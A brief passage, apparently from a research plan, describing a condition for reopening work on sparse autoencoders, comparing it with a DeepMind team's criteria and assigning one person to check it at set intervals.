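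The reopening condition is more specific than the DeepMind team's conditions for returning to SAEs, and it also covers the case where the simple method gets worse. It is useful only if somebody checks it, so under the plan one person does this at a set interval.
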